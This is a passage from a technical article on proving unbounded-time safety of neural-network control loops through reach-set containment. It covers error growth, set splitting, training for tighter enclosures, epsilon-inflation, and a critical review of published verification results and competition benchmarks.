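Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, measured how quickly this kind of error can dominate. Their network predicts the fill levels of two connected water tanks four seconds ahead, with a constant inflow, and they apply it repeatedly to its own output. This system is a learned model rather than a control loop. A control loop also feeds a network's result back into the network, so the same errors should matter there, but the numbers may differ.

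They trained three networks with three layers and three with eight, counting activation layers separately. For each network, they propagated zonotopes from 20 initial sets for up to 40 steps, reducing the zonotope order to 20 after every step. They compared the enclosures with 2,000 sampled trajectories per run.

With three layers, all enclosures stayed finite. They were 1.3 times as wide as the sampled sets at first and 4.3 times as wide after 33 steps, with a maximum of 6.9. With eight layers, the median width passed a million after 11 steps and reached 2.9 × 10³⁷ after 30. Between those points it grew by an average of about 40-fold per step. Over the same period, the sampled sets shrank by more than four orders of magnitude.

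In 41 of the 60 eight-layer runs, the width exceeded 1,000, and in the other 19 it stayed below 10. A growth factor that rises with the size of the set would produce this pattern, because sets below a threshold would shrink and sets above it would grow rapidly. Fingerhut and colleagues don't report the threshold, but the pattern suggests that smaller initial sets might have prevented many of the failures.

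They also tested whether order reduction caused the growth. Raising the order from 20 to 200 made the enclosures about ten times smaller after 20 steps. But for both the tanks and a pendulum model, the enclosures still typically first became 100 times as wide as the sampled set at the same step. That leaves the relaxation error, which builds up from layer to layer, as the most likely cause.

Measurements of single passes through a network support the same conclusion. For eight-layer networks with one input, the zonotope enclosure was on average 1.44 times as wide as the sampled output. The affine bounds of CROWN, a widely used network verification method, were 1.26 times as wide, and those of α-CROWN, which optimises the slopes α, were only 1.002 times as wide. If the same excess arose at every step of a loop, the loop would have to shrink its sets to less than 0.69 of their width per step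 for a later set to fit inside an earlier one with zonotopes, and to less than 0.79 with CROWN. With α-CROWN, 0.99 would be enough, but each enclosure took 4.3 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for CROWN.

### What splitting costs

Splitting can fix both relaxation error and lost dependence, even if the cuts aren't in the ideal place. In the loop with u = −1.5x, suppose the tool divides [−a, a] into three equal parts. The outer parts contain no switching point, so the tool handles them exactly. The middle part grows by a factor of 1.25, from a half-width of a/3 to 0.417a, but stays inside [−a, a]. The three parts together therefore contain all their successors, and the run closes in one step.

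Splitting gets harder in higher dimensions because the number of pieces grows exponentially. With four intervals per state variable, a uniform grid has 16 cells in two dimensions, 4,096 in six and about 17 million in twelve. In Rober's comparison, splitting the initial set verified the two-dimensional system in 21 seconds but failed on the six-dimensional quadrotor. Having more pieces also makes it harder to check whether the stored ones cover the new ones.

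Adaptive methods are meant to split the set only where splitting helps. Everett and colleagues describe one that simulates trajectories, then repeatedly bisects the piece whose enclosure extends furthest beyond the sampled states. The contraction-guided method instead splits the pieces with the worst computed contraction rates. This seems the better criterion for proving that a reach set falls inside an earlier one, because a piece can have a loose enclosure and still shrink. Neither method removes the exponential growth in the worst case.

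Splitting neurons avoids a grid over all state variables, but the number of cases can double with each unstable neuron. The tool also has to restrict the state to the values allowed in each case. In the example, splitting the first neuron gives the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. If the tool replaces ReLU(x) with x in the first case but still lets x range over all of [−a, a], the second neuron stays unstable, and the next states range from −0.25a to a. The other case mirrors this, so together they give [−a, a], a growth factor of 1. With any disturbance, the reach set would then not fall inside an earlier one. Keeping each case's condition on x makes the second neuron stable and reduces the growth factor to 0.5.

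Akinwande and colleagues address this in their tool, CLIPPER. It puts the plant and all copies of the controller into one computation graph, and can split either a neuron or the range of a state variable at any step. CLIPPER builds on a verification method that carries the conditions from earlier splits into later bounds.

### Train the controller for tighter enclosures

Two controllers can behave almost identically even though one is much harder to verify. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained controllers for a unicycle, a simple vehicle model that moves forward and turns, in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*. At every training iteration, they computed CROWN boxes over the whole time horizon and added the boxes' volumes to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Training with a weight of 4 on this term instead of 0.05 produced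 much tighter boxes but nearly the same sampled trajectories.

Fingerhut and colleagues measure a box by the sum of its widths. This avoids a problem with volume, which can be small even while the box grows in one direction, if the box is thin in another.

A second loss term is meant to encourage containment more directly. From a chosen step onwards, it penalises changes in the lower and upper bounds between consecutive boxes. Chaudhury and colleagues report that without this term the boxes often kept growing or moved past the goal, and that with it one run achieved containment, with the 23rd set inside the 22nd. However, the term also penalises shrinking, which the containment test needs. Penalising only outward movement of the bounds would fit the test better.

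Training can also change how the tool bounds the network. Fingerhut and colleagues build a network as the difference Φ₊ − Φ₋ of two parts that never decrease when an input increases. On a box with lower corner p and upper corner q, every output lies between Φ₊(p) − Φ₋(q) and Φ₊(q) − Φ₋(p), so the tool only has to evaluate each part at those two corners. They add the width of this interval to the training loss. In a test with the tanks, giving the width a small weight reduced the enclosure from 1.88 times the width of the sampled outputs to 1.00 times, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the repeated runs, enclosures for these networks stayed close to the sampled sets even with eight layers.

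The tanks are a favourable case, because a higher level in either tank never leads to a lower level later. A function that rises and falls is harder. On [0, 2], the function 1 − |x − 1| rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the computed interval must be at least as wide as the total rise and fall, which is 2 here, so even perfect training leaves it twice as wide as necessary. Stabilising controllers also need more than a monotone form for the controller alone. If the tool adds the controller's output range to the plant separately, the loop with u = −1.5x still has a growth factor of 3.5, so the whole closed-loop map would need the monotone form.

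Some methods remove the error that comes from approximating the network, or work to reduce it throughout training. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) gives an example in which most of the overestimation over four steps comes from approximating the network. It proposes a training method that leaves only the plant for the tool to approximate. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) passes whole zonotopes through the controller and the critic, a second network that estimates how good each action is, and trains both for a combination of accuracy and robustness.

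*Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) trains a controller on a condition that implies contraction, meaning that trajectories move closer together. The loss is zero only if interval bounds prove the condition on every piece of the chosen region. A zero loss doesn't guarantee that a reachability tool will compute a growth factor below 1, because the tool may use different bounds from those used in training.

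Computing sets at every iteration slows training. Rober points out that these sets don't have to be sound, since a sound tool will check the finished controller. An early version of this idea estimates the sets from simulations. In one example it took 0.33 seconds, compared with 31.8 seconds for a sound multi-step calculation, and the sets looked similar.

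## When the sets stay small or drift but never fit

Some runs fail to close even when every enclosure is exact. Consider the loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k), where the disturbance w(k) can be anything between −1 and 1. An interval [−a_k, a_k] becomes one with half-width

a_{k+1} = 0.5a_k + 1.

With an initial half-width of 1, the next half-widths are 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. They keep growing toward 2 without reaching it, so no set fits inside an earlier one. With an initial half-width of 3, the next is 2.5, so the set fits inside the initial one at step 1, which makes the larger initial set easier to prove safe.

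According to *Polyhedral Control Design* (Houska, Müller and Villanueva, 2024), if all eigenvalues of a linear loop's matrix have absolute value below 1, the reach sets converge to a limit that does not depend on the initial set, and every invariant set contains this limit. Here the limit is [−2, 2]. Exact reach sets that approach it from inside never contain it, so checking against a different earlier set can't help.

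Rounding can accidentally make a reach set in such a run fit inside an earlier one. In double precision with outward rounding, the half-width becomes exactly 2 at step 53, and the check succeeds one step later. A loop that converges more slowly could need thousands of steps.

### Inflate, propagate and check again

It is better to enlarge a set on purpose. Enlarging 1.875 by 10% gives 2.0625. One step of the loop turns this into 2.03125, which fits, so [−2.0625, 2.0625] is invariant. The technique is known as epsilon-inflation, and a review of *Epsilon-inflation in verification algorithms* (1996) credits S. M. Rump with introducing it. For a run that has not closed by step k, it works like this:

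1. Choose a set Y_0 that contains X_k with room to spare.
2. Compute step-by-step enclosures Y_1, Y_2, … from Y_0.
3. If some Y_m lies inside the union of Y_0, …, Y_{m−1}, that union is invariant. If it and X_0, …, X_k avoid the unsafe set, the loop is safe forever.
4. If no Y_m fits after a few steps, enlarge the latest one and start again from it.

As with a convex hull, the tool has to propagate the enlarged set Y_0 itself, because checking that the old X_{k+1} lies inside Y_0 doesn't prove safety. For example, if a loop multiplies its state by 1.05 at each step and starts from [−1, 1], the next set has half-width 1.05 and fits inside an enlarged set of half-width 1.1. But the state can reach 1.1025 one step later and grows forever. Propagating the enlarged set gives a half-width of 1.155, which is larger than 1.1, so the correct test fails.

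The states that inflation adds also need a safety check. In the first example, let the unsafe set be all x ≥ 2.02. The original sets all stay below 2, but the inflated set extends to 2.0625 and its successor, Y_1, to 2.03125, so both overlap the unsafe set. The tool can often resolve this by computing more successors. Here the next set, Y_2, has half-width 2.015625, so it lies inside Y_1 and avoids the unsafe set. Y_2 is also invariant, because the successors of its states are among the successors of Y_1, which Y_2 contains. The true states are in Y_2 from step k+2 onwards, and the original run covers the earlier steps. *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors* calls this kind of tightening "decreasing iterations".

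A tool can also inflate the set after every step, as long as it tests the successor before inflating it. With 10% inflation, the half-widths in the example go from 1 to 1.65 and then to 2.0075. The uninflated successor of 2.0075 is 2.00375, which fits, so the check succeeds. If the tool inflated the successor before testing it, the half-widths would approach a new limit of about 2.44 from below, and no set would fit inside an earlier one. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* describes a tool for checking C control programs that handles rounding in a similar way, iterating with an enlarged map and testing with the ordinary one. Mayer (1998), in *Epsilon-Inflation with Contractive Interval Functions*, proves that for interval maps that contract, inflating every iterate produces a strict inclusion after finitely many steps.

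### How much to inflate

The tool can estimate how much wider the set needs to be from the increases in its half-width. From 1.75 to 1.875 the increase is 0.125, half the previous increase. If the increases keep halving, the rest add up to another 0.125, so the tool should aim for a half-width slightly above 2. In several dimensions, it can make this estimate for each face or coordinate. A bad estimate wastes time but can't make the proof wrong, since the tool still tests the result.

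For linear loops with a convex disturbance set W, Houska and colleagues give an exact method for constructing an invariant set. Here A is the loop's matrix, and S_N is the set of states that the disturbances alone can produce in N steps from the origin. If AᴺW ⊆ αW for some α below 1, then S_N scaled by 1/(1 − α) is invariant. In the earlier rotating loop, with disturbances from a square of half-width 0.1, two steps scale the square by 0.64. This gives N = 2 and α = 0.64, so the scaling factor is about 2.78. S_2 is an octagon that extends 0.213 along each axis, and the invariant set extends 0.592. This set must still avoid the unsafe set and contain some X_k. For a ReLU loop, the method applies only if no neuron is unstable on the enlarged set.

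A linear program by Trodden finds the smallest invariant polyhedron with given face directions. If no such polyhedron exists, the program is unbounded, and the remedy is to change the directions instead of inflating further.

Without a linear model, a tool can try a fixed ladder of sizes. *Relational Abstract Domains* uses powers of two. In the example, the ladder would replace 1.5 with 2, which closes at once. With a coarse ladder, the enlarged set may reach the unsafe set, and the C analyser's developers had to choose finer steps to remove some false alarms. They also found that enlarging every variable at every step can keep the bounds from settling. If a program repeats x := y + c and y := ax + b, enlarging y makes x larger, and x then pushes y past the bound just chosen. Their analyser therefore runs some ordinary steps first and delays further enlargement when a variable has just become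 stable.

When Müller and colleagues turned off inflation for the image classifier they had used to compare plain boxes with CH-zonotopes, the number of images with containment fell from 100 to 50, and the number certified fell from 30 to 9. With inflation on, they lengthened each generator by 0.1% plus a fixed 0.01 in units of the chosen direction. For harder networks, they let both amounts grow during the run.

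If the loop contracts everywhere, too much inflation does not prevent closure. *A linear programming approach to approximating the infinite time reachable set* (2019) proves that, for such linear systems, an invariant set enlarged by a ball of any radius still maps into itself. But neural loops often contract only near the state where they settle. With a disturbance of 0.05, the earlier example a_{k+1} = 0.8a_k + 0.1a_k² closes only for half-widths between about 0.29 and 1.71. So a tool should start with a small inflation and increase it gradually.

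Another approach is to start with the safe set and shrink it, which avoids having to grow a set from X_0. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, divide the safe set into boxes and repeatedly remove those from which they can't show that some allowed input keeps the state in the remaining set. There are finitely many boxes, so the procedure must stop. The same idea works with a fixed controller, but the final set may be empty or miss part of X_0.

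### Variables that never return

Inflation can't help with a variable that keeps drifting in one direction. Suppose one car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the lead car's position increases by 2.8 metres per step, so every new set contains positions that no earlier set contains. No set ever fits inside an earlier one, even if the cars are safe.

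The gap between the cars behaves differently. Suppose the network reads only the gap g, in metres, and sets the follower's speed to 28 + (g − 10) metres per second. The gap then changes according to

g(k+1) = g(k) + 0.1(28 − 28 − g(k) + 10) = 0.9g(k) + 1.

A gap between 8 and 12 metres becomes one between 8.2 and 11.8, so the run closes at step 1.

Adding the gap as an extra face direction is not enough if the tool still bounds the positions. Octagons bound sums and differences of variables as well as the variables themselves. In Bacci and colleagues' adaptive-cruise-control example, the octagonal reach sets bounded the gap and excluded a crash, but they moved along the road with the cars and never fell inside an earlier set. With a template that bounded the gap but not the absolute positions, a later set did fall inside an earlier one.

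Dropping a variable completely is sound under two conditions. The next values of the remaining variables must not depend on it, either through the plant or through the network, and the unsafe set must not depend on it either. The remaining variables then form a loop of their own. The first condition would fail if the follower's network also took the follower's map position as input, and the second would fail if the road ended at a cliff, because the unsafe set would then depend on position.

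When only the first condition fails, the tool can still let the variable take every value, but the enclosures become larger. The network analysis must then cover every value. In their analysis of a cart that balances a pole, Bacci and colleagues leave the cart's position free, although it is one of the network's inputs. Their mixed-integer encoding contains a constant M that must be larger than any neuron's value. If the position has a nonzero weight in the network's first layer, no finite M is large enough, and the encoding leaves out distant positions. They also removed the benchmark's limit on the position, so the property concerns only the pole's angle.

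Angles often need wrapping instead of dropping. The heading of a vehicle that drives in circles grows forever, but 370 degrees is the same direction as 10 degrees. The tool can subtract full turns if the plant and network behave the same at both values. This usually holds when they use only the sine and cosine of the heading, but not when the network takes the raw angle as input.

Clocks and counters have no such symmetry unless they repeat or stop at a maximum. *A Static Analyzer* can bound event counters because each counter in its target system increases at most once per clock cycle and the system has a maximum continuous operating time. With a cycle of 10 milliseconds and a limit of ten hours, a counter that starts at 0 can't pass 3.6 million. The proof covers only those ten hours, so the system must restart before they end.

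### Cycles and slow directions

A loop may settle into a repeating pattern instead of a single state. For example, let the next state be −2x clipped to [−1, 1], which a small ReLU network can compute. Starting from X_0 = [0.8, 1.2], the next sets are {−1}, {1}, {−1} and so on. X_2 = {1} fits inside X_0, but no set fits inside the one just before it, so the comparison has to span a whole period. Müller and colleagues prove a version of their containment theorem for sets several steps apart, and their tool compares each new set with the ten most recent ones that it has simplified. The test would still miss a cycle longer than this stored history.

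The period also may not be a whole number of steps. Suppose the state moves around a circle by 1 radian per step, and X_0 is an arc of 0.2 radians. Each later set is an arc of the same length in a new place, so none fits inside a single earlier one. But 44 steps are almost exactly seven turns, and the first 44 arcs together cover the circle, so the union test passes at step 44. If the loop also pulls nearby states towards the circle, a ring around the whole circle can be invariant, and errors along the circle no longer matter.

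Position along the circle is a marginally stable direction, meaning the loop neither shrinks nor stretches differences in it (its growth factor is 1). Such a direction is harder to handle on a line, which doesn't close on itself as a circle does. Any error added at each step then makes every interval grow, however much the tool inflates it. Even without such errors, the sets only just fit, so the relaxed theorem, which requires a margin, can't confirm containment.

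If a quantity stays constant, the tool should store it as a fixed parameter instead of recomputing it at each step, which adds new errors. If the loop contracts very slowly, inflation works in principle but needs a large set. For example, if the loop contracts by 0.1% per step, the set's half-width must be at least 1,000 times the error added at each step.

Cai and colleagues encountered a slow direction in a camera-based emergency-braking system. Their grid has 100 by 100 cells, each covering 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. With a step of 0.05 seconds, a car in the slowest row moves at most 0.015 metres per step. That is enough to touch the next cell, so the tool adds the whole cell. The enclosure therefore spreads from the farthest cell to the obstacle in about 100 steps, or five seconds, although a car travelling at 0.3 metres per second would need more than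 three minutes.

The one-step method proved no cell safe, even for cars that were far away and almost stationary. Computing two steps at once proved 384 cells safe, and computing three proved 2,669. With the three-step method, reducing the controller's rate from 20 to 5 decisions per second cut the share of undecided cells from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the car moves farther between roundings to the grid. However, the slower controller performs slightly worse, and the proof applies only if the real system also runs at the lower rate.

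### Flat sets

A set with zero width in some direction can't contain one with positive width in that direction. In Bacci and colleagues' cruise-control problem, the follower starts at exactly 36 metres per second. Its speed can differ after one step, so a later reach set fits inside the initial set X_0 only if every trajectory's speed has returned to exactly 36.

If the speed varies later in the run, the tool can compare with a later set or start from a slightly thicker one, say 35.9 to 36.1 metres per second. A proof for the thicker set also covers the original. If a variable is constant throughout, such as the lead car's speed, substituting its value and removing it from the state is simpler.

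Some inflation formulas leave flat sets flat. Kreinovich, Mayer and Starks study one such rule in *On a Theoretical Justification of The Choice of Epsilon-Inflation in PASCAL-XSC*. It moves each end of an interval outwards by ε times the interval's width, so with ε = 0.1 it turns [1, 3] into [0.8, 3.2] but leaves [2, 2] unchanged. Müller and colleagues avoid this by adding a fixed amount. When a zonotope has too few generators, they first add the missing directions, and the fixed amount gives these a positive length. This makes the outer generator matrix invertible, which their containment check requires.

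### When the loop itself is at fault

A run may also fail because the loop is unsafe or unstable. One simulated trajectory that enters the unsafe set shows that the loop is unsafe, provided the simulation is accurate enough, but an enclosure that touches the set does not. Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations from each cell of the braking system and found that 3,463 of the 10,000 cells contained unsafe starts. The three-step method left another 3,868 cells undecided. Those cells may be safe or may contain unsafe starts that the simulations missed.

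Random disturbances rarely reveal the worst case, because they tend to cancel out. In the loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k), the state usually stays well inside [−2, 2] under uniformly random disturbances, while holding w at 1 drives it towards 2. The simulations should therefore include disturbances that stay at their extremes or switch between them. They should also run much longer than the reachability analysis, since a deviation that grows by 0.1% per step takes almost 700 steps to double.

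If the loop settles at a state where no neuron switches, the eigenvalues of its linear approximation there give a sharper test. An eigenvalue with absolute value above 1 means the loop is unstable at that state. An absolute value of exactly 1 points to a drifting or marginal direction. If all the absolute values are below 1, small deviations die out, although large ones may not.

For a run that doesn't close, these checks are best made in the following order:

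1. Simulate long trajectories with extreme disturbances. If one enters the unsafe set, stop and fix the controller.
2. Plot the range of each variable. If one moves steadily in one direction, use differences, wrap it or drop it under the two conditions above. If the remaining variables still grow without limit in simulation, the loop is unstable.
3. If the enclosures widen while the trajectories draw together, reduce wrapping or relaxation error first.
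4. Look for zero widths in the earlier sets. Thicken the initial set or remove constant variables.
5. If the sets move around but keep returning to the same region, compare across a whole period or with the union.
6. If each set contains the previous one and the increases are shrinking, inflate. If the increases stay constant, look for a marginal direction.
7. If the run still doesn't close, stop at a time limit and report the result as inconclusive, since some safe loops never pass any version of the test.

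## What published runs have proved

Two projects, from 2018 and 2021, used reach-set containment to prove unbounded-time properties of neural control loops with two to six state variables. The leading tools of 2026 handle up to twelve variables, but nearly all their reported proofs cover only a fixed time horizon.

### Seven learned plants that reach a target and stay there

In 2018, Dutta and colleagues trained controllers to bring a system into a target set T around the origin and keep it there forever. They simulated each plant's differential equations, trained a ReLU network on the data to predict the next state, and trained a second ReLU network to control the first. The two networks combine into a single ReLU network that computes one step of the loop.

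Each enclosure is a template polyhedron. The tool Sherlock computes the range of the next state along each template direction. It alternates between a fast gradient-based local search and a mixed-integer solver that looks only for improvements larger than a tolerance ε. The resulting bounds are valid and at most ε looser than the tightest ones. Sherlock can also bound several steps at once by chaining copies of the loop.

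After i steps, the bounds can be more than iε looser than the best possible, contrary to a lemma in the paper, because the loop can amplify earlier errors and the template adds wrapping. For the rotating square, boxes with ε = 0 have a half-width of 1.28 after two steps, while the true set has a half-width of 0.64. The proofs don't depend on the lemma, since a loose enclosure is still sound.

To prove that the state enters T and stays there, the algorithm computes X_k from the initial set, and then X_{k+l}, which encloses everything reachable from X_k in l more steps. As printed, it succeeds if

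X_k ⊆ T and X_{k+l} ⊆ X_l.

The last set is probably a misprint for X_k. The two versions agree when k = l, but otherwise the printed one can accept a loop that keeps leaving the target. For example, suppose the loop updates its state by F(x) = 2 − |x − 1|, which a ReLU network with two hidden neurons can compute. Starting from 0, the state goes to 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. Let the target be T = [1.5, 2.5], with k = 2 and l = 1. Then X_2 = {2} lies in T and X_3 = {1} equals X_1, so the printed test passes, although the state is outside T at every odd step.

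Replacing X_l with X_k does not fully fix the test. With k = l = 2, X_4 = {2} fits inside X_2, and X_2 lies in T, but the state still visits 1 at step 3. The algorithm must also check that the sets between X_k and X_{k+l} lie in T, and the published description omits this check.

The omission could affect all seven benchmarks, because each invariance proof appears to use an l of at least 2. Even if the tool skipped the check, its results show that the state returns to the target every l steps and stays bounded in between. The table lists the total number of hidden neurons in the plant and controller, and the time for the invariance proof alone.

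| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons per step | Steps l | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 269 | 2 | 2.8 s |
| 2 | 2 | 421 | 2 | 1 min 3 s |
| 3 | 3 | 778 | 5 | 3 min 10 s |
| 4 | 3 | 478 | 3 | 18 s |
| 5 | 3 | 425 | 16 | 111 min 45 s |
| 6 | 3 | 762 | 4 | 9 min 19 s |
| 7 | 4 | 731 | 8 | 22 min 1 s |

The number of chained steps seems to affect running time more than the size of the network does. Benchmarks 4 and 5 have the same number of state variables and similar networks, but benchmark 5 took about 375 times as long. It chains 16 copies of the loop, which together contain 6,800 hidden neurons.

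The proofs are about the learned plant, so extending them to the original system would require a bound on the plant network's prediction error.

### Controllers that choose between two actions

Bacci and colleagues verified agents trained by reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error in simulation. Their networks score a short list of actions, such as "accelerate" and "brake", and the loop carries out the highest-scoring one. The control input therefore jumps at the boundary between two actions, and a set of states that crosses the boundary splits in two.

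The tool handles each combination of a current polyhedron, an action and a case of the plant separately (a ball in the air and a ball hitting the ground are two cases). For every template direction, it maximises over the possible next states with a mixed-integer linear program. If a neuron has input z and output y, the program adds a variable s that is 0 or 1 and requires

0 ≤ y − z ≤ Ms and 0 ≤ y ≤ M(1 − s),

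where M is a large constant. Setting s = 0 forces y = z, and setting s = 1 forces y = 0, so together the two cases describe the ReLU exactly. Further inequalities state that the chosen action scores at least as high as the others. If two actions tie, the tool follows both.

For linear plants, the only over-approximation comes from fitting a template polyhedron around each piece. For nonlinear plants, the tool divides the relevant variables into small intervals, bounds the plant's output on each with interval arithmetic, and adds the resulting lookup table to the program.

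They tested the method on three problems:

- **Bouncing ball.** A ball starts 7 to 10 metres up and loses a tenth of its speed at each bounce. The agent can hit it downwards, which changes its velocity by 4 metres per second, and should keep it bouncing. The paper doesn't spell out the unsafe set.
- **Cruise control.** A car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The agent accelerates or brakes by 1 metre per second squared, and the gap must stay positive.
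- **Cart-pole.** The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole within 12 degrees of upright.

The networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, or 32 for the ball.

### Rectangles, octagons and hand-made templates

The success of the cruise control proof depended on the choice of template. Rectangles bound the two cars' positions separately without directly bounding the gap between them, so the enclosure soon includes collisions. Octagons bound the gap, but they also bound the absolute positions, which keep increasing as the cars drive, so the reach set never falls inside an earlier one. The proof succeeded with a custom template that uses eight directions to bound the gap, the difference in speed, the follower's acceleration and the leader's speed from both sides, and leaves the absolute positions unbounded.

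Rectangles and octagons also failed for every cart-pole agent. The custom template for the cart-pole is an octagon over only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Rectangles and octagons both worked for every ball agent. Octagons reached containment 34 steps earlier on average but took 7 seconds longer.

Each run had a 300-second limit on a four-core machine. The averages below cover successful runs only, and the number of polyhedra excludes redundant ones.

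| Problem | Template | Agents proved safe | Closing step | Polyhedra | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | rectangles | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Ball | octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
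| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

A reach set can fall inside an earlier one after very little simulated time. On average, this took 27 milliseconds of motion for the cart-pole agents with the shorter step and 2 seconds for those with the longer step. The cruise-control runs with exact sensors needed about 47 seconds of driving.

Bacci and colleagues also tried a simpler method. It computed, from the network alone, the ranges of observations where each action is possible, then used these ranges as switching rules for the plant. It failed on every agent, either by reaching the unsafe set or by running out of time. This fits the earlier finding that enclosures grow when a tool stops tracking how controls depend on states.

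### How far to trust these numbers

Five of the 22 agents were proved safe under sensor error, down from 20 without it. Five is a lower bound on the number of safe agents, because a run can fail even when the agent is safe. A run fails if its enclosure touches the unsafe set, which may be due to states the loop never reaches, or if it exceeds 300 seconds. The published table doesn't separate these outcomes, and the paper reports no crashes from simulation. Sensor error also makes the analysis harder, because the tool has to follow both actions from every state where the error could change the decision.

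The time limit also distorts the averages. In runs with sensor error, the reach set fell inside an earlier one at step 226 on average, compared with step 467 in runs without sensor error. The average is probably lower because runs with sensor error that needed more steps timed out.

A more serious problem is that the printed starting conditions for cruise control include cases where even an agent that always brakes would crash. The leader starts 40 to 50 metres along the road and the follower 0 to 10 metres, so the gap can be as small as 30 metres. The follower starts at 36 metres per second, which is 8 metres per second faster than the leader. Braking at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 8 seconds to match the leader's speed, and in that time it closes 8 × 8/2 = 32 metres, which is more than the smallest gap.

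With these values, no agent could be safe from every start, so either the runs used other values or the proofs are wrong. The first seems more likely, since an illustration in the same paper uses different starting gaps, of 20 to 40 metres. Readers could check this in the public code.

The cart-pole proofs may also not cover every cart position, because the constant M described earlier can exclude distant ones. If a network reacts to position, then far enough from the centre it will normally push in only one direction, and the pole will fall. So either the agents proved safe ignore position, or their proofs depend on this exclusion.

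### Which method was first

In 2018, Dutta and colleagues reported proofs that systems controlled by neural networks reach a target and stay there, which is an unbounded-time property. Bacci and colleagues are therefore too broad in describing their 2021 method as the first for verifying the unbounded-time safety of neural networks that control dynamical systems. Their paper cites a different 2018 paper by Dutta, on the output ranges of single networks, but not the one on control.

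It would be fair to make the narrower claim that the 2021 method allows disturbances, takes plants given by equations, stores unions of polyhedra and states a correct containment condition. The 2018 analysis allows no disturbances and stores one polyhedron per step, and its containment condition, as printed, needs the two repairs above.

The runtimes are hard to compare. Dutta and colleagues used 24 cores, and their table lists no failed attempts, so it gives no success rate. Only three of their seven benchmarks finished both phases (reaching the target and staying there) within 300 seconds. Both projects used templates fixed in advance, and the 2021 results suggest that a standard template often isn't enough.

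Later runs have closed too, including those described earlier for Cai and colleagues' taxiing aircraft and for one of Chaudhury and colleagues' controllers.

### Seven years of competition with the same horizons

The friendly competition for neural control loops began in 2019 with three tools and five benchmarks. One tool was Sherlock, which had by then been extended to plants described by differential equations. Its proofs in Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, cover between 2 and 20 seconds. One benchmark required a pole to reach the upright position and remain there, but two of the three tools had no result for it.

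Sasaki and colleagues published the latest competition report on July 3, 2026. It keeps three of the 2019 systems, with the same time horizons: cruise control for 5 seconds, a unicycle for 10, and TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating arm, for 20. In 2019, Sherlock took 329 seconds to prove the unicycle property. Three tools now prove the same property from the same initial set in 7 to 11 seconds, partly because of faster hardware.

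The table shows how many seconds three of the four current tools took on selected benchmarks. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as acting continuously instead of at sampling instants, so its results are for a different kind of control loop.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
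| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | not proved | 67 | 825 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | not proved |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | not proved | no result | not proved |

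On the twelve-dimensional quadrotor problem, CORA finished in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with an initial set one hundredth as wide.

No tool has solved the docking benchmark, which limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to the nonlinear form of this limit. The margin is also very thin. In the tightest corner of the initial set, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure 2% too wide there fails.

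The controllers are still small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The benchmarks are the same as the previous year's, and the set of solved instances has barely changed. The most notable progress was in speed. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

For some of these benchmarks, a proof for all time would make little sense. In the cruise-control model, the leading car keeps braking even after it reaches zero speed, so it starts driving backwards after about 16 seconds. The aircraft-avoidance benchmark ends when the two aircraft have passed each other. But a quadrotor that hovers and a cart that balances a pole are meant to run indefinitely.

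### A ten-second result that implies safety forever

One of the competition's finite-horizon results is enough to show that a reach set falls inside an earlier one, although Sasaki and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. The 2026 cart-pole benchmark requires the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity to stay within 0.001 of zero from 8 to 10 seconds after the start. CORA proved this in 227 seconds for an initial set shrunk to 40% of its width in each coordinate. That set allows positions and angles up to 0.04 and velocities up to 0.02.

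At 8 seconds, three of the four state variables are therefore well inside the initial set. The specification doesn't mention the fourth, the cart's velocity, but the benchmark's equations bound it. They relate the cart's acceleration a to the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω by

a cos θ = 9.8 sin θ − 0.064ω − 0.32 dω/dt.

While θ and ω stay within 0.001 of zero, the cart's velocity can change by at most about 0.00064 + 0.0099s over s seconds. If the velocity at 8 seconds is v, the cart then moves at least

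|v|s − 0.00064s − 0.005s²

during the next s seconds. But it can't move more than 0.002, because its position stays between −0.001 and 0.001. Taking s = 0.64 gives |v| ≤ 0.007, well below the 0.02 that the initial set allows.

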